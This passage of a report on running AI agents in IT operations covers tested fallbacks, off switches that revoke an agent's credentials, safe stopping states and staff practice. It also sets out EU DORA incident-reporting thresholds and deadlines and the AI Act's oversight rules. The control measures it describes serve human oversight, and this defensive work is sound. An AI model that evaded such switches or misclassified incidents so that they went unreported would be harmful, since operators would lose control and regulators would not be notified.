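Automated decisions need a tested fallback. Routing can return to fixed rules and the on-call engineer, and a capacity system can use the last reliable forecast with extra headroom. The company also needs enough people to take over the work. If an agent handles 70 alerts a day and each would take an engineer 18.4 minutes, the average at Adobe, losing the agent adds about 21 hours of work a day, or nearly three full shifts. If the company can't call in three engineers, it should decide beforehand which alerts to ignore. It should also try out the fallback plan on an ordinary day.

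Any on-call engineer should be able to stop the model without the owner's permission. The off switch has to work even when the systems that the model manages are down, and it should remove the model's credentials instead of just telling it to stop. Microsoft says that on Azure, taking a group of resources away from the agent revokes all its access to that group. An automatic switch like Delta's is a useful addition, but it can't react to an error that the evaluation scores miss.

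Switching off the automation must also leave the system in a safe state. An autoscaler should keep the current number of machines when it stops, not return to a default that may be far too low. If an agent is stopped halfway through a repair, the engineer needs a list of what it has already changed.

Engineers could handle one shift a month without the model to test the fallback and limit their loss of skill. Capacity planners could write down their own forecast each quarter before they see the model's. If either group gets slower or less accurate over the year, the company has reason to schedule more practice or give the model less work.

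### When a wrong severity becomes a missed report

An incident's severity also has legal consequences for banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires them to classify incidents in their information systems and report the major ones to their regulator. The firm's management remains responsible whether a person or a model classifies the incident.

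Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772 defines a major incident. It must affect a critical service, and it must either involve malicious access that could lead to data loss or meet at least two of six thresholds:

- **Clients and transactions:** for example, more than 10% of the clients who use the service, or more than 100,000 clients.
- **Reputation:** for example, media coverage or repeated complaints.
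- **Duration:** longer than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime for a service that supports a critical function.
- **Geography:** an impact in at least two member states.
- **Data:** a harmful loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality.
- **Cost:** more than €100,000.

Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301, a firm must send the first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from the classification. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

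Suppose a bank's payment service fails at 9:00 for 12% of its clients. By just after 11:00, the incident has passed the thresholds for clients and downtime. If an engineer classifies it as major at 11:15, the bank must notify its regulator by 15:15. Suppose instead that a model rates the incident as minor at 9:05, because most payments still work, and an engineer repairs the service at 13:00 and closes the incident record without changing the severity. The rule for late classification gives the bank four hours to notify the regulator once it finds the mistake, but if nobody reviews the incident, the bank never sends the notification.

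A triage model can make this mistake even if it predicts the company's usual severity levels perfectly, because those levels may not measure clients, countries or costs. The result of the legal test can also change during an incident. A bank should therefore check separately whether the incident meets the legal thresholds, and repeat the check while the incident is open and again before closing it. The model can flag an incident as possibly major, but a person should confirm any decision that an incident is not major.

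How alerts are grouped and closed can also affect whether a firm identifies a major incident. Minor incidents can together count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and jointly meet the criteria. Most firms must check for this every month, but they will miss the pattern if an agent has closed each occurrence as a false alarm. It is also unclear whether a firm is "aware" of an incident when only its software has processed the alert, so it would be unwise to assume that the 24 hours begin when a person first looks.

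### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has stricter rules for AI systems classified as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers cloud providers and data centres. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

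The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component". According to its recitals, a system qualifies only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify.

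On the narrow reading, ordinary triage and capacity models are therefore not high-risk. They send incidents to teams and keep services fast and affordable, and nobody markets them as protection against injury or fire. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, describes a "narrow gateway" into the high-risk category for infrastructure.

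One argument for the broad reading is that hospitals and emergency services use cloud systems, so a wrongly closed alert could endanger people. The Commission also justifies the category partly by the social and economic disruption that a failure could cause. The exclusion covers systems intended *solely* for efficiency or automation, and an operations agent that also handles alerts from a data centre's cooling, power and fire systems may have a safety purpose.

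The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May before the amendment took effect, give some support to this concern. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not keep a system out of the high-risk category, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A company therefore can't avoid the rules just by adding an approval step. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises makers of general-purpose agents to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or the stricter rules will apply.

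The narrow reading fits the amended text better for a model that only routes software incidents or forecasts server demand. A slow server might indirectly affect a patient, but that does not make safety the model's intended purpose. The broad reading is much stronger for a model that decides which cooling or fire alerts people see. A company that buys a general-purpose agent and gives it that job may also take on a provider's legal duties, because the Act assigns them to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk.

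Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties resemble the arrangement of an owner and a switch. However, the nursing experiment suggests that awareness of automation bias alone may achieve little.

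The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment moved the date for critical infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028. According to McCann FitzGerald, high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Operations agents change often, and it is unclear whether replacing the underlying language model would count as a significant change.

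On either reading, companies must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The July amendment softened this duty, which was previously to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Practice shifts without the model and replays with planted mistakes would be a reasonable way for an operations team to provide that support.
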